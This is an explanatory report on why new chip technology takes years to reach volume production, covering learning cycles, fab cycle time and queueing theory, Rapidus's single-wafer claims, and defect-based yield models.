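# How cycle time, yield learning and reliability testing limit the speed of new chip technology

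## What must happen before a new device can be sold in volume?

A computer chip is a piece of silicon that carries many tiny electronic components, called devices, and the wiring that connects them. The most common device is the transistor, a switch that turns a current on or off. Another is the memory cell, which holds one bit of data. Chip makers constantly improve their devices, mostly by shrinking or rearranging a design they already produce. Less often, they introduce a new device with a structure, material or physical mechanism that nobody has used in volume production, which takes far longer.

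In a conference report published by Cadence, which sells chip-design software, speakers from industry put the gap between academic success and high-volume manufacturing at about 10 years. They were referring to the FinFET, a transistor with an upright fin of silicon, and damascene copper, a method of inlaying copper wires. Counting from the start of the research gives perhaps 15 years. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, gives its long-term transistor research a horizon of 8 to 10 years in its annual report for 2025. These are round figures from people looking back or planning ahead, not measurements, but they agree.

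To sell a new transistor in volume, a manufacturer must put billions of working copies on one chip. Most of the chips it makes must work, last for years and sell at a price customers will pay. A laboratory can claim success with a single device. At a 2025 conference, TSMC showed a transistor with a carbon-nanotube channel that combined a record current with very low leakage, but it remains a research result.

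That factory is called a fab. Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) says that one costs billions of dollars and takes several years to build. Few companies both design and make chips. Nvidia, Apple and many others only design them, and hire a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs. TSMC had over 60 percent of the foundry business in 2024. The fab makes chips on wafers, discs of silicon that move through it in lots of typically 25. It builds up each wafer in patterned levels, called mask layers because a machine prints each one through its own mask, much as a screen printer uses a separate stencil for each colour.

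A node is one generation of the whole manufacturing process, such as TSMC's N3 or N2. Its name once gave the size of the smallest feature, but according to Stanford University it is now only a label. New nodes arrive much more often than new devices. TSMC went from fins to nanosheets (thin stacked ribbons of silicon) at N2, and Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 roadmap of imec, a Belgian research centre, places the next change of transistor type at the 0.7 nm node.

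### From one transistor to a full process

Intel's Tri-Gate transistor, its version of the FinFET, is a good example because the company published so many dates for it. The gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off, wraps around three sides of the fin, so it controls the current better than a gate lying flat on top. Intel dates the invention to 2002.

Intel's slide deck *Components Research Enabling Breakthroughs Technology* divides the following years into evaluation and integration. In the early 2000s researchers built all the rival shapes and compared them. In the mid-2000s they moved the device onto ordinary bulk silicon to save money, and then had to catch up with the flat transistor, which by then had strained silicon and a new gate material. Because the old device keeps improving while the new one is developed, a Tri-Gate transistor that would have beaten the flat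 transistors of 2002 could still have lost to those of 2006.

Integration means fitting the device into a process with hundreds of steps, each of which acts on everything already on the wafer. The heat needed for a later film can push atoms out of place in the transistor underneath. A device that works alone may therefore fail in the full process, and engineers must then change it or its neighbours. Intel's *22nm Announcement Presentation* (2011) lists the milestones in order: a transistor with one fin, then several fins, then memory cells, then a complete process flow. Intel then selected Tri-Gate for its 22 nm node, optimised it for volume and transferred it to the production fabs. Semiconductor Digest's *Look Now for Answers in the Next Decade* describes how Intel starts with university research, studies a few options in-house, and commits more resources as the risk falls.

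In June 2006, Intel still placed Tri-Gate at an unspecified point after the 45 nm node (Intel, 2006). It showed a memory test chip with more than 2.9 billion transistors in September 2009 and a working processor in May 2011, with production due in the second half of that year (Bohr and Mistry, 2011, *Intel’s Revolutionary 22 nm Transistor Technology*). Tri-Gate therefore took about nine years to reach production, about seven of them before the test chip. Some of that delay may have come from Intel's schedule rather than the device. Intel started a new node every two years, in 2007, 2009 and 2011, so a device that missed one presumably had to wait for the next.

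### From a process to a product

Test chips, which are not sold, are full of memory arrays and measuring structures that help engineers locate faults. Engineers make a batch of wafers, measure them, find out what went wrong, change the process and repeat. Each round is called a learning cycle, and its main purpose is to raise yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

TSMC's report for 2025 covers nodes at different stages of this process. Work on A14, due in 2028, centred on yield learning and on setting up a manufacturing baseline, a standard recipe against which engineers judge every change. For N2, TSMC moved from consolidating the baseline to raising yield. It also completed N2's reliability qualification, the tests that a process must pass to show that its chips will last. Engineers can't wait ten years for the results, so they run test chips at raised temperature and voltage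 to age them faster.

Meanwhile, customers design their chips using a process design kit, which Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A moves closer to production as PDK 0.9 becomes available* describes as a package of transistor models, design rules and other data for one particular process. Version 0.9 matters because it is based on measurements of real silicon. Intel has released that version for its 14A node and plans version 1.0 for early 2027, risk production for the second half of that year and mass production in 2028. Risk production means making product wafers before the process is fully proven, so the maker may have to throw them away. TSMC's A14 node is on nearly the same schedule, with risk production in the second half of 2027 and mass production a year later, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (2026). Each node uses a second generation of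 a transistor type that its maker already produces, so neither introduces a new device.

During the ramp that follows, output and yield rise to normal levels. Applied Materials, which sells fab equipment, draws the ramp as a curve that climbs steeply through start-up and flattens in high-volume manufacturing, but says that real ramps are less smooth. High volume therefore comes later than the announced start of volume production. TSMC's N2 process entered volume production in 2025. Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026) reports that N2 brought in 3 percent of TSMC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 30 percent for the 3 nm family.

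These stages overlap. During 2025, TSMC was raising N2's yield, qualifying its reliability and starting volume production while customers finished designs for it. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an economic analysis, found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they developed it, so part of it is lost when the process moves to another fab. Intel addressed this with a policy called "Copy Exactly!", under which production fabs reproduce the development fab's process as closely as they can.

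### Where the time goes

Four things use up the calendar along this path, and they respond to different remedies.

Processing time is the time machines spend working on the wafer, such as growing a film, etching with a gas, heating it in a furnace or printing a pattern with a scanner. For a given set of machines, physics and chemistry determine how long these steps take.

Wafers spend weeks or even months in the fab, most of it waiting for busy machines, according to EmbeddedRelated, a website for engineers. Queue length depends on the factory's load, so a company can cut some of this waiting time by keeping spare machines or letting urgent lots jump ahead.

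Testing a process change takes time because one good wafer proves little. Engineers often split a lot, run some of its wafers under the new settings and the rest under the old, and compare yields. Bohn (1995), in *The Impact of Process Noise on VLSI Process Improvement*, used yield data from five fabs to estimate how much results vary for reasons unrelated to the change being tested, and argued that fabs with less of this noise have more potential to learn. If a change adds one point of yield and wafers differ by several points anyway, engineers need many wafers to tell the improvement from chance. They also need far more evidence for a buyer who accepts one failure in a million chips than for one who accepts one in a thousand.

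Thinking covers reading the results, working out the cause of a fault, and choosing the next experiment. The same economic analysis concluded that learning came from deliberate efforts to improve yield and was not a by-product of making more wafers. People set the pace of this work, so it is the obvious target for AI. Forecasters of AI progress care how much of the development time thinking takes, because some of them expect AI to speed up the development of better chips, which would then speed up AI. The smaller that share is, the weaker this feedback loop is likely to be.

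The line between thinking and the other three is less clear in practice. Chip History's *Faster learning cycles* describes chip companies that centralised or outsourced their analysis laboratories to save money, and then waited one or two weeks for answers that had taken a day or less. Much of development is serial, so engineers needed each answer before they could decide the next step. Waiting two weeks instead of one day adds 13 days to a learning cycle, and seven such cycles in a row add a quarter of a year. Part of that delay was thinking, since researchers also lost time getting back into the problem. Most of it was probably samples in transit or in a queue, which better thinking would not have shortened.

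### The sum

The pieces fit together in a rough formula:

development time ≈ N × L + Q

N is the number of learning cycles that must happen one after another. L is the average length of a cycle, which is the total time spent processing, waiting, gathering evidence and thinking. Q is the time needed for any final testing that cannot overlap with the cycles.

N, the number of rounds that have to come one after another, is easy to overestimate. Scott Thompson, a University of Florida professor and former Intel manager, guessed in an article by Lammers (2011) that developing Tri-Gate took hundreds of thousands of wafers. Even 100,000 wafers would make 4,000 lots of 25. If each lot had waited for the result of the one before, even at a week per lot, the work would have taken 77 years, so Intel must have run nearly all of them in parallel. Extra wafers let a company try more things at once, but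 they shorten development only if they reduce N.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a device needs 10 cycles of 12 weeks each, followed by 24 weeks of testing, for a total of 144 weeks. Each cycle has 4 weeks of processing, 5 of waiting, 1 of gathering evidence and 2 of thinking. Eliminating the thinking time would save 20 weeks, or 14 percent. Making better decisions, so that the device needs only 6 cycles of the same length, would save 48 weeks, or a third. In this example, better decisions save more time than faster ones. The example does not show whether AI can make better decisions.

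More process control early in development can reduce both the number of learning cycles and their duration, according to Sutherland and Price in *Process Watch*, a column on inspection and measurement in fabs. A shorter cycle does not necessarily bring the product to market sooner, though. *Why and How Fabs Should Focus on CT Improvement*, a page by the vendor INFICON, describes the benefit as more cycles and a more competitive product. That makes sense for a company with a fixed two-year schedule, which will tend to use the time saved for extra experiments.

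The formula is crude because cycles differ in length and engineers test many single steps on partial runs that take a fraction of the full time. It is still useful because anyone who uses it to claim a speed-up has to state which term shrinks.

### What "floor" can mean

A floor is the shortest time a stage could take. The term is useful only when its conditions are stated, because people use it for limits of quite different strength.

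Physics limits how much engineers can shorten reliability tests. The tests use heat to make a chip age faster, but above a certain temperature the chip starts to fail in ways it never would in normal use, so the results no longer predict its lifetime. More money or intelligence would not change that temperature, although a better understanding of the failures might let engineers test closer to it.

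Other minimum times depend on the equipment available. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the printing method for the finest mask layers, took about 10 years to get from the first scanner to volume manufacturing, according to imec. For the next version, high-NA EUV, imec planned for only three years and set up an intensive programme to prepare masks, materials and measurement in advance. That target had not yet been met, but it suggests that imec did not consider ten years a fixed minimum.

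Some of the minimum time before volume sales depends on how much proof customers choose to require. In 2025 TSMC finished qualifying a 12 nm version of RRAM, a memory that stores data as electrical resistance, for consumer products. Automotive qualification of the same memory was still under way, because car makers demand more proof. Similarly, TSMC's N4P process entered its third year of volume production in 2025, while TSMC was aiming to complete full automotive qualification of a version based on it at the end of 2026. Some of that gap may reflect TSMC's priorities or extra development work rather than testing time.

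Several limits can together set the minimum time for a single stage. In a reliability test, the customer's standard sets how many years of use the test must represent, physics limits how much heat can shorten the test, and the number of test ovens the company has bought limits how many chips it can test at once.

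## Why does a wafer take months to make, and how short could that be?

A leading-edge wafer takes about four months to make, from entering the fab to leaving it. This cycle time is the largest part of L, the length of a learning cycle, whenever engineers need a complete wafer.

### Where the days go

An advanced logic wafer goes through 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to a 2017 article in Semiconductor Engineering. The Semiconductor Industry Association put the maximum at 1,400 in a 2021 post quoted by EmbeddedRelated. Before each step, the wafer has to travel to the right machine and wait its turn. After many steps, it goes to another machine that measures the result.

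Even the time at a machine includes a lot of waiting. Robert Leachman, who studies fab performance at the University of California, Berkeley, told Semiconductor Engineering that a scanner may spend only a minute on each wafer, yet 45 minutes can pass before a robot can take the lot away. Wafers travel in lots of 25, so each one waits for the other 24. Raw process time excludes this waiting, because it is the time one wafer would take if it never waited for a machine or for other wafers.

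Each transport trip is quick, but there are many of them. Cars on overhead rails carry the lots in sealed boxes, and a large fab can have 10 kilometres of rail and several hundred cars. At an assumed five minutes per trip, 1,000 trips would take three and a half days.

Measurement adds time without changing the wafer, but cutting it may not save any time. Sutherland and Price's point about process control in development seems to hold for cycle time too. A manager at KLA, which sells measurement and inspection machines, told Semiconductor Engineering that the fabs with the best cycle times do more process control. He has an interest in saying so, but a fab that finds a fault fifty steps late must scrap or repair every wafer processed in the meantime.

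Waiting for machines takes the most time of all, and two results from queueing theory explain why.

### How many lots are in the fab

John Little, an American operations researcher, proved in 1961 that the number of items in a system depends only on how fast they arrive and how long they stay. If a fab holds W lots on average, starts S lots a day and keeps each lot for C days on average, then

W = S × C

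This is true because the same total can be counted in two ways. Over a long period of T days, the fab starts S × T lots, and each spends C days inside, which makes S × T × C lot-days. Counting the lots in the fab every day and adding up the counts gives W × T lot-days. The two totals must match, so W equals S × C. Lots already inside on the first day or still inside on the last make the match inexact, but the error shrinks as T grows.

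In KLA's example, a fab that holds 12,000 lots and starts 4,000 a month has a cycle time of three months (12,000 ÷ 4,000). This calculation works only if lots leave as fast as they enter. If the fab finished only 3,000 lots a month, unfinished lots would pile up and cycle time would rise towards four months or more. For that reason, a reader who commented on the article prefers to divide by the number of lots finished.

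By Little's law, a fab that starts 1,000 lots a month and takes 120 days to finish each one holds about 4,000 lots. To reach 50 days at the same output, it has to hold fewer than 1,700, however fast its machines are. The law does not explain why the lots are there.

### Why waiting rises so steeply

The British mathematician John Kingman published an approximation, also in 1961, for the average wait at a single machine:

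wait ≈ V × u / (1 − u) × t

Here t is the average time the machine spends on a lot, and u is its utilisation, the share of its available time that it spends working. V measures irregularity. It is the average of two squared ratios of standard deviation to mean, one for the gaps between arriving lots and one for the processing times. V is 0 if both are perfectly regular, and 1 if lots arrive and finish at random.

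The table gives the average wait, in hours, for a job that takes one hour. For the last column, ten identical machines share one queue and V is 1.

| Utilisation | One machine, V = 1 | One machine, V = 0.5 | Ten machines, V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.5 | under 0.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 19 | 9.5 | 1.7 |

Raising a machine's utilization from 90 to 95 percent adds about 6 percent to its output but more than doubles the time lots wait for it. The wait grows because time lost when no lot has arrived can't be recovered, and a busy machine has few spare hours to clear the backlog after a breakdown.

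A fab can shorten the queue by running its machines less, making the flow of wafers more regular or having several machines of the same kind. A marketing director at ASML, which makes scanners, told Semiconductor Engineering that a fab at very low utilisation can run at raw process time. Fabs rarely choose that because their machines cost so much. INFICON's *Cycle Time Improvement for 300mm Fabs* lists the pressure to keep tools busy as a feature of fabs that use 300 mm wafers, the size used for all leading-edge chips. Breakdowns, faulty set-ups and operator delays make the flow less regular, and better scheduling, perhaps by AI, would help mostly by making it more regular.

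INFICON notes that larger fabs have fewer one-of-a-kind tools. A development line is small, and a new material may need a machine that no other product uses, so the fab probably owns just one. The queue for that machine would behave like the second column of the table, not the last. Semiconductor Engineering also reports that cycle time is longest when a process is young and falls as it matures, so engineers wait longest for results when they most need them.

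### Days per mask layer

Chips differ in complexity, so engineers compare fabs by dividing cycle time by the number of mask layers. In 2017, Leachman put the average at 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best fabs at 0.8. Most of the other figures that EmbeddedRelated collected are higher. Berkeley's benchmarking programme found 1.4 to 2.8 days at five fabs in 1999 and 2000, a 2010 survey by the consultancy IC Knowledge found an average of 2.5 for 300 mm fabs, and an engineer then at Qualcomm gave 1.5 to 2 in 2019. EmbeddedRelated estimates 1 to 2 days, more likely in the upper part of that range.

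The 2017 article put the number of layers at 40 to 50 for 28 nm and 60 for 14 and 10 nm, and forecast 80 to 85 for 7 nm and 100 for 5 nm. At roughly a day per layer, a wafer would take about 40 days at 28 nm and 100 days at 5 nm. The 5 nm forecast assumed that chip makers would not have EUV lithography and would have to print the finest layers in several passes. Chip makers did adopt EUV, and *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru, 2024) charts six and a half times as many EUV masks at N3 as at N7. The 100-day figure therefore describes a process that the industry largely avoided, and it is no guide to present nodes.

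Current figures are harder to get, because fabs keep their cycle times secret. The Semiconductor Industry Association said in 2021 that a wafer takes about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks (98 to 140 days) in advanced processes. The number now quoted most often for leading nodes is 120 days. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) calls this typical, but it reports a talk by Rapidus, a Japanese foundry founded in 2022 that sells itself on speed and benefits if its competitors look slow. Ishimaru, who works at Rapidus, said in 2024 that a wafer takes nearly six months, about 50% longer. Since 120 days falls within the trade association's range, it is a fair working figure, though not a measured one. At that rate, a process with 100 layers takes 1.2 days per layer.

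The ratio of this cycle time to raw process time, the time a wafer would take with no waiting, is even less certain. The reader who commented on Little's law wrote that fabs often aim for a ratio of two to three, which would put the raw process time at 40 to 60 days for a cycle time of 120 days. In 2025 Rapidus gave 50 days for the most urgent lots in a conventional fab. That is in the middle of the range, but both figures are rough and may agree by chance. Urgent lots still wait a little, so the true ratio in that fab would be somewhat above 2.4.

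### Hot lots

The easiest way to make one lot faster is to process it ahead of the others. Fabs call this a hot lot, and for the most urgent ones staff may keep the next machine empty until the lot arrives. If Rapidus is right about conventional fabs, top priority cuts a lot's cycle time from 120 days to 50 without new equipment.

Speeding up hot lots slows the others. By Little's law, the average cycle time stays the same as long as the fab holds the same number of lots and has the same output. If the average is 120 days and 5 percent of lots are hot and take 50 days, the ordinary lots take about 124 days, which few customers would notice. If 20 percent are hot, the ordinary lots take nearly 138 days, and the hot lots also begin to queue behind one another.

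Hot lots delay other lots mainly because machines stand idle waiting for them. If a machine at 90 percent utilisation loses 2 percent of its available time this way, the average wait rises by a quarter under Kingman's formula, because the lost time comes out of the 10 percent that was spare. Hot lots are therefore practical only when there are few of them.

Learning cycles in process development are often already shorter than 120 days. A company in a hurry to prove a new process gives its test wafers priority, and engineers can run only part of the process when a question concerns just a few layers. Someone who claims that AI or a new fab design would cut learning cycles from 120 days to 50 may therefore be counting time that development teams already save.

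### One wafer at a time

Some machines, mainly furnaces and cleaning baths, process wafers in batches. A batch of several lots makes good use of an expensive machine, but it can't start until all the wafers arrive, and none can leave until it ends. A furnace that treats 100 wafers in five hours has the same throughput as a single-wafer machine that takes three minutes per wafer, 20 wafers an hour. But the single-wafer machine finishes a lot of 25 wafers in 75 minutes, while the furnace takes five hours, and the lot may first have to wait for three others to fill the batch.

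Trecenti, a joint venture of Hitachi and the Taiwanese foundry UMC, built a fab about 25 years ago that processed wafers one at a time. *Single-Wafer Technology in a 300-mm Wafer Fab* (Ikeda, Nemoto and Funabashi) describes how its engineers replaced every long heat treatment with a short one. For example, hardening the oxide between transistors had taken 10 to 20 minutes at about 1,000 °C. After they changed the oxide and the thin layer beneath it, this took 20 seconds at the same temperature. They also developed a cleaning solution that cut etching time to a tenth. The paper reports a cycle time of 0.25 days per layer, with high yield, on a 0.18 micrometre logic process.

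The fab probably ran slower than that most of the time. Semiconductor Digest's *Is total single wafer the fundamental change the industry needs?* gives the fab's normal pace as 1.0 day per layer and its record as 5.8 days for a 25-layer chip (0.23 days per layer). The normal pace was good for its time, but a well-run conventional fab could have matched it, so the big gain was for rushed lots.

Single-wafer processing has drawbacks too. Ikeda and colleagues found that faster film deposition sometimes made the films less even, and that the wafers could be more sensitive to damage from plasma, the electrically charged gas that many etching machines use. According to Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits*, some single-wafer tools have lower throughput than batch tools, which raises costs and could even lengthen cycle time. Kingman's formula explains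 why cycle time could lengthen. If a fab replaces its furnaces with too few single-wafer machines, their utilisation rises, and the longer queues cancel the time saved.

### Rapidus's claim

Atsuyoshi Koike, who was president of Trecenti, now runs Rapidus. In *Up and Running with Rapidus*, a talk at the Hot Chips conference, Koike (2025) claimed that a fab with only single-wafer machines would make a wafer in 50 days, or 15 if the lot is "super hot". For a fab with a conventional mix of batch and single-wafer machines, he gave 120 days, or 50 for a super hot lot.

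He credited the numbers to in-house research and did not say how many layers, how large a lot or how busy a fab they are based on. Ishimaru's slides include a simulation from a 2000 paper by Koike, in which single-wafer processing cut cycle time by 40 percent with lots of 25 wafers and by 60 percent with lots of 13. Applied to 120 days, those cuts would leave 72 days with lots of 25 and 48 with lots of 13, which is close to the claimed 50. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the 50 days depends on small lots as much as on the machines.

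The table below compares the claimed speeds with the others for a process with 100 layers. The last column shows how many wafers a team could finish in a year if it made them one after another and lost no time between them.

| Days per layer | Cycle time (days) | Passes per year | Whose pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 200 | 1.8 | Slow end of EmbeddedRelated's range |
| 1.2 | 120 | 3.0 | Rapidus's figure for conventional fabs |
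| 0.8 | 80 | 4.6 | Best fabs in 2017, from Leachman |
| 0.5 | 50 | 7.3 | Rapidus's claim, standard lots |
| 0.23 | 23 | 16 | Trecenti's record |
| 0.15 | 15 | 24 | Rapidus's claim, hottest lots |

Finishing a wafer in 15 days allows 3.6 hours per layer. In a process with 1,000 steps, that is under 22 minutes per step, including the trip to the next machine. A lot that occupies a scanner for 45 minutes, Leachman's figure, could not keep up that pace, so lots would have to be smaller, or wafers would have to move on before the rest of their lot was finished.

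Trecenti's record makes 15 days look more achievable than it is, because each layer now takes more steps. Freescale's 90 nm process, which is newer than Trecenti's, had 55 layers and 350 steps, or about six steps per layer. A current process with 100 layers and 1,000 to 1,400 steps has 10 to 14 per layer. If Trecenti's process also had about six steps per layer, its record lot took around 52 minutes per step. At that speed, 1,000 steps would take 36 days and 1,400 steps 51 days. To reach 15 days, Rapidus would need to be roughly two and a half to three and a half times as fast per step as Trecenti's record lot.

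Rapidus processed its first pilot-line lot quickly, but the result is weak evidence of how long a complete chip would take. The lot entered the line on 16 June 2025, and Koike gave the wafer processing time as 12 days and 18 hours. Converge Digest's *Hot Chips 2025* (2025) reported working transistors 12 days after the lot went in, but Koike's dates put the electrical results at 10 July, 24 days after. He gave no layer count, and engineers who want to test transistors can leave out most of the wiring above them. The line had also just opened, so the lot can hardly have had to queue.

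Nothing published in 2026 confirms either number. In April, the Japanese economy ministry's decision on further support, *Rapidus社への追加支援の決定* (METI, 2026), listed verifying the fast-turnaround machines, transport and control systems as work for the fiscal year that was just starting. Analysts at Futurum Group still described a 50 percent cut in turnaround time as a goal, with test data yet to come. In July, Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (2026) noted that Rapidus had not published a yield figure.

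By November, Bloomberg had reported that Rapidus had yet to make working SRAM, the fast memory inside every processor (Shilov, 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻*, a Taiwanese account of the same story from 聯合新聞網, adds that engineers needed it by the summer and were also struggling with dust in the cleanroom. Rapidus replied that it still aims to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, and it declined to discuss technical details. The story relies on unnamed sources and concerns yield, not speed. But 16 months passed between the first transistors and the report, enough for about ten passes of 50 days. If the report is right, either Rapidus was not yet running at that pace or ten passes were not enough to get SRAM working.

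### Masks, testing and packaging

A new design needs masks before the first wafer can start. A survey of mask makers cited by Semiconductor Engineering found that making and shipping a mask took an average of about 7 days at 28 nm, nearly 13 at 16 and 20 nm, and under 9 at 14 nm. The respondents expected 9.5 days at 10 and 7 nm. Most of the growth came from writing the mask, because the electron beam that draws the pattern takes longer when the pattern is finer. A newer machine with 262,144 beams could write a mask in 10 hours instead of 30.

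Work on separate masks overlaps, so a set of 100 takes less than 100 times as long as one. A single writer would still need 42 days to write the whole set at 10 hours per mask, and a mask shop with several writers has other customers. The fab can begin once the masks for the lowest layers arrive, since it will not need the top ones for weeks. A learning cycle that changes only a temperature or a gas flow needs no new masks, but changing the pattern adds a week or two unless engineers ordered several versions of the mask in advance.

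After the last layer, workers test each chip on the wafer with fine probes, cut the wafer up, put the good chips into packages and test them again. The Semiconductor Industry Association allowed up to six weeks for assembly, testing and packaging. In a chart from the Dutch chip maker NXP, which EmbeddedRelated reproduces, the fab takes 14 of the 21 weeks. The remaining seven weeks probably include some time in storage, because NXP keeps a stock of finished but unpackaged chips.

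Process engineers seldom have to wait for packaging, since they can probe a wafer between steps or as soon as it is finished. Customers and engineers who want to test a packaged product do have to wait. Six weeks of packaging adds about a third to a cycle time of 120 days. If Rapidus reached a cycle time of 15 days, the same six weeks would make up nearly three quarters of the total, and speeding up the fab further would save customers little time.

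### How short could it be?

Some steps take a minimum time for a given recipe. Atomic layer deposition, which grows very thin films, adds roughly one layer of atoms at a time, so a film twice as thick takes twice as long. An anneal, or heat treatment, has to last until the atoms have moved as far as the engineers want. A hotter anneal is quicker, but it also moves atoms that should stay where they are. A more aggressive gas speeds up an etch but may cut into the layer below. In exposure, the light-sensitive coating needs a certain dose of light, and the power of the light source determines how long that takes.

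Most of the processing time goes to the hundreds of deposition, heating, cleaning and etching steps around exposure, rather than to exposure itself. The fastest conventional scanners of 2017 handled 275 wafers an hour, or one every 13 seconds. EUV scanners are slower, but even at a minute per layer, exposing 100 layers would take less than two hours.

Trecenti's 20-second anneal shows that a processing time that seems fixed by physics can depend on the choice of material. The older treatment took 10 to 20 minutes because one particular oxide required it, and a different oxide removed that requirement. Much of the industry's 90 to 120 day cycle time came from furnaces and queues, though Dean Strausl, who ran an electronics supply-chain association, told Semiconductor Digest that he had once shared the industry's view of it as something close to a law of nature.

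For a process with 100 layers, three sets of conditions give three different floors:

- *No waiting at all.* If each step took five minutes of processing and five of transport, a single wafer would need about 7 days for 1,000 steps and 10 days for 1,400. The five-minute figures are assumptions, and no fab works like this.
- *Priority lots in a fab with only single-wafer machines.* Two to five weeks seems reasonable. The upper end is Trecenti's record pace per step, applied to 1,000 steps. The lower end is about what Rapidus claims, and nobody has shown it for a complete leading-edge chip.
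- *Priority lots in a conventional fab.* The figure is about 40 to 60 days, from the two soft estimates of no-wait time given earlier.

Ordinary lots in a busy fab will always take longer than these, and how much longer depends on how many idle machines the owner will pay for. Development teams start from the third case, where a full-length pass takes about 50 days, not from 120 days. Moving to a fab of the second kind would cut that to between 14 and 35 days, which is one and a half to three and a half times as fast. That speedup requires a purpose-built fab and a lot of money, and better thinking alone would not achieve it.

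## How does a fab learn to make a device that works?

The first complete wafers from a new process have few working chips, and sometimes none. *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Bohn, 1995) cites one new product whose yield stayed close to zero for several months and another whose yield rose 14-fold in two years. The number of learning cycles engineers need to raise yield depends on the kinds of faults in the process and how easy those faults are to see.

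### Three kinds of fault

A fab loses some entire wafers to breakage or gross mistakes. The share of wafers that survive is called the line yield, and it ranged from under 80 percent to over 95 percent in the five plants that Bohn studied. Individual chips on the surviving wafers can also fail, for three main reasons.

Random defects typically come from particles that land on the wafer and break a wire or join two that should be separate. The particles can land anywhere, so the next wafer fails in different places. Engineers reduce these defects by cleaning the machines, gases and liquids.

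Systematic faults appear in the same place on chip after chip because some feature of the layout does not suit the process. For example, two wire ends close together may merge whenever the scanner is slightly out of focus. To fix these faults, engineers have to change the recipe or the layout, and a new layout needs new masks.

A chip with a parametric fault performs every function correctly but misses its specification because it is too slow or leaks too much current. The usual cause is a film or a dimension that has drifted from its target. The number of chips lost this way depends partly on the maker, who can sell some of the slow ones as a cheaper product.

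Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry*, use "parametric" more broadly, for any step that falls outside its tolerances. They consider such errors more serious in new processes than in mature ones, because engineers do not yet understand a new process's settings well.

At the 130 nm node and above, failures were mostly random defects that a foundry could find and fix on its own, according to Electronic Design's *Improving Yield With Retooling and Robust Infrastructure* (2008). Semiconductor Engineering reports that systematic faults are becoming the main concern at the most advanced nodes, and that they take more time, effort and money to remove. Fixing them can require changes to chip layouts, which a foundry needs its customers' help to make.

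### Why large chips are harder to make

Suppose that killer defects fall at random, with an average of D0 per square centimetre. A chip of area A then has A × D0 of them on average. Divide the chip into a very large number n of tiny squares. Each square has a chance of A × D0 / n of containing a defect, so the chance that all n are clean is

(1 − A × D0 / n)ⁿ

As n grows, this approaches

Y = exp(−A × D0)

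where exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. This is the Poisson yield model. With 0.4 defects per square centimetre, it gives a yield of 67 percent for a chip of 1 cm² and 4 percent for one of 8 cm², which is close to the largest chip that a scanner can print in one exposure. If engineers cut D0 to 0.1, the small chip improves to 90 percent and the large one to 45. The same learning raises output of the small chip by about a third and output of the large chip 11-fold.

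Real defects cluster because a scratch, or a dirty part in one machine, puts many of them in the same area. Ten defects on one chip kill only that chip, but if they scatter they may kill ten. In a Poisson distribution, the variance of the number of defects equals the mean, but Bohn cites work by the yield researcher Stapper in which the variance may be ten times the mean. The Poisson model therefore underestimates the yield of large chips.

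The usual correction lets the defect density vary from chip to chip. If it follows a gamma distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of very dirty chips, then averaging the Poisson formula over that curve gives the negative binomial model:

Y = (1 + A × D0 / α)^(−α)

A small α means strong clustering. As α grows, the formula approaches the Poisson formula. The table uses an α of 2 for illustration.

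| Chip area | D0 (per cm²) | Poisson | Negative binomial, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² | 0.4 | 67% | 69% |
| 1 cm² | 0.1 | 90% | 91% |
| 8 cm² | 0.4 | 4% | 15% |
| 8 cm² | 0.1 | 45% | 51% |

The defect density inferred from yield therefore depends on the formula. An 8 cm² chip that yields 15 percent has a D0 of 0.4 under this negative binomial model and 0.24 under the Poisson model. Both models are approximations. Bohn considered another clustered distribution, the Neyman, but it did not seem to fit his wafers well.

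Designers can also raise the yield of large chips by including spare circuits. Suppose an 8 cm² processor has 64 identical cores of 0.1 cm² each, plus 1.6 cm² of shared circuits that must all work. The maker sells it as a 60-core chip, so up to four cores may fail. At a D0 of 0.4, each core works with a probability of 96 percent, and at least 60 of the 64 work on 89 percent of chips. The shared circuits work on 53 percent of chips. The overall yield is therefore 47 percent, compared with 4 percent if every core had to work.

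That is slightly more than the same chip would yield without spares at a D0 of 0.1. By giving up four cores, the designer lets the maker start selling long before engineers cut the defect density to 0.1. Spares don't help against a systematic fault that breaks every core.

### One learning cycle

In a new process, some contacts (the tiny metal plugs that join a transistor to the wires above it) may not fill completely.

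Engineers may catch the fault while the wafer is still in the fab. After selected steps, an inspection machine compares each chip with its neighbours and flags the differences. According to Semiconductor Digest, engineers have to raise the machine's sensitivity to find the harmful defects, and then pick a few dozen of them out of thousands of harmless ones. An unfilled contact may not show up at all, because the gap is inside the metal.

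Electrical tests find faults that inspection misses. One common test structure is a chain of thousands of contacts connected in series. If a single contact is open, no current flows, so the test reveals a fault but not which contact caused it.

Memory arrays narrow the search for a fault because each cell has an address, so a tester can write to every cell, read it back and plot the failures on a map. A single dead cell suggests a local defect, and a dead row suggests a break in the wire that serves it. Failures concentrated near the edge of the wafer suggest a machine that treats the edge differently from the centre. The map shows where on the chip a fault lies, but not in which layer.

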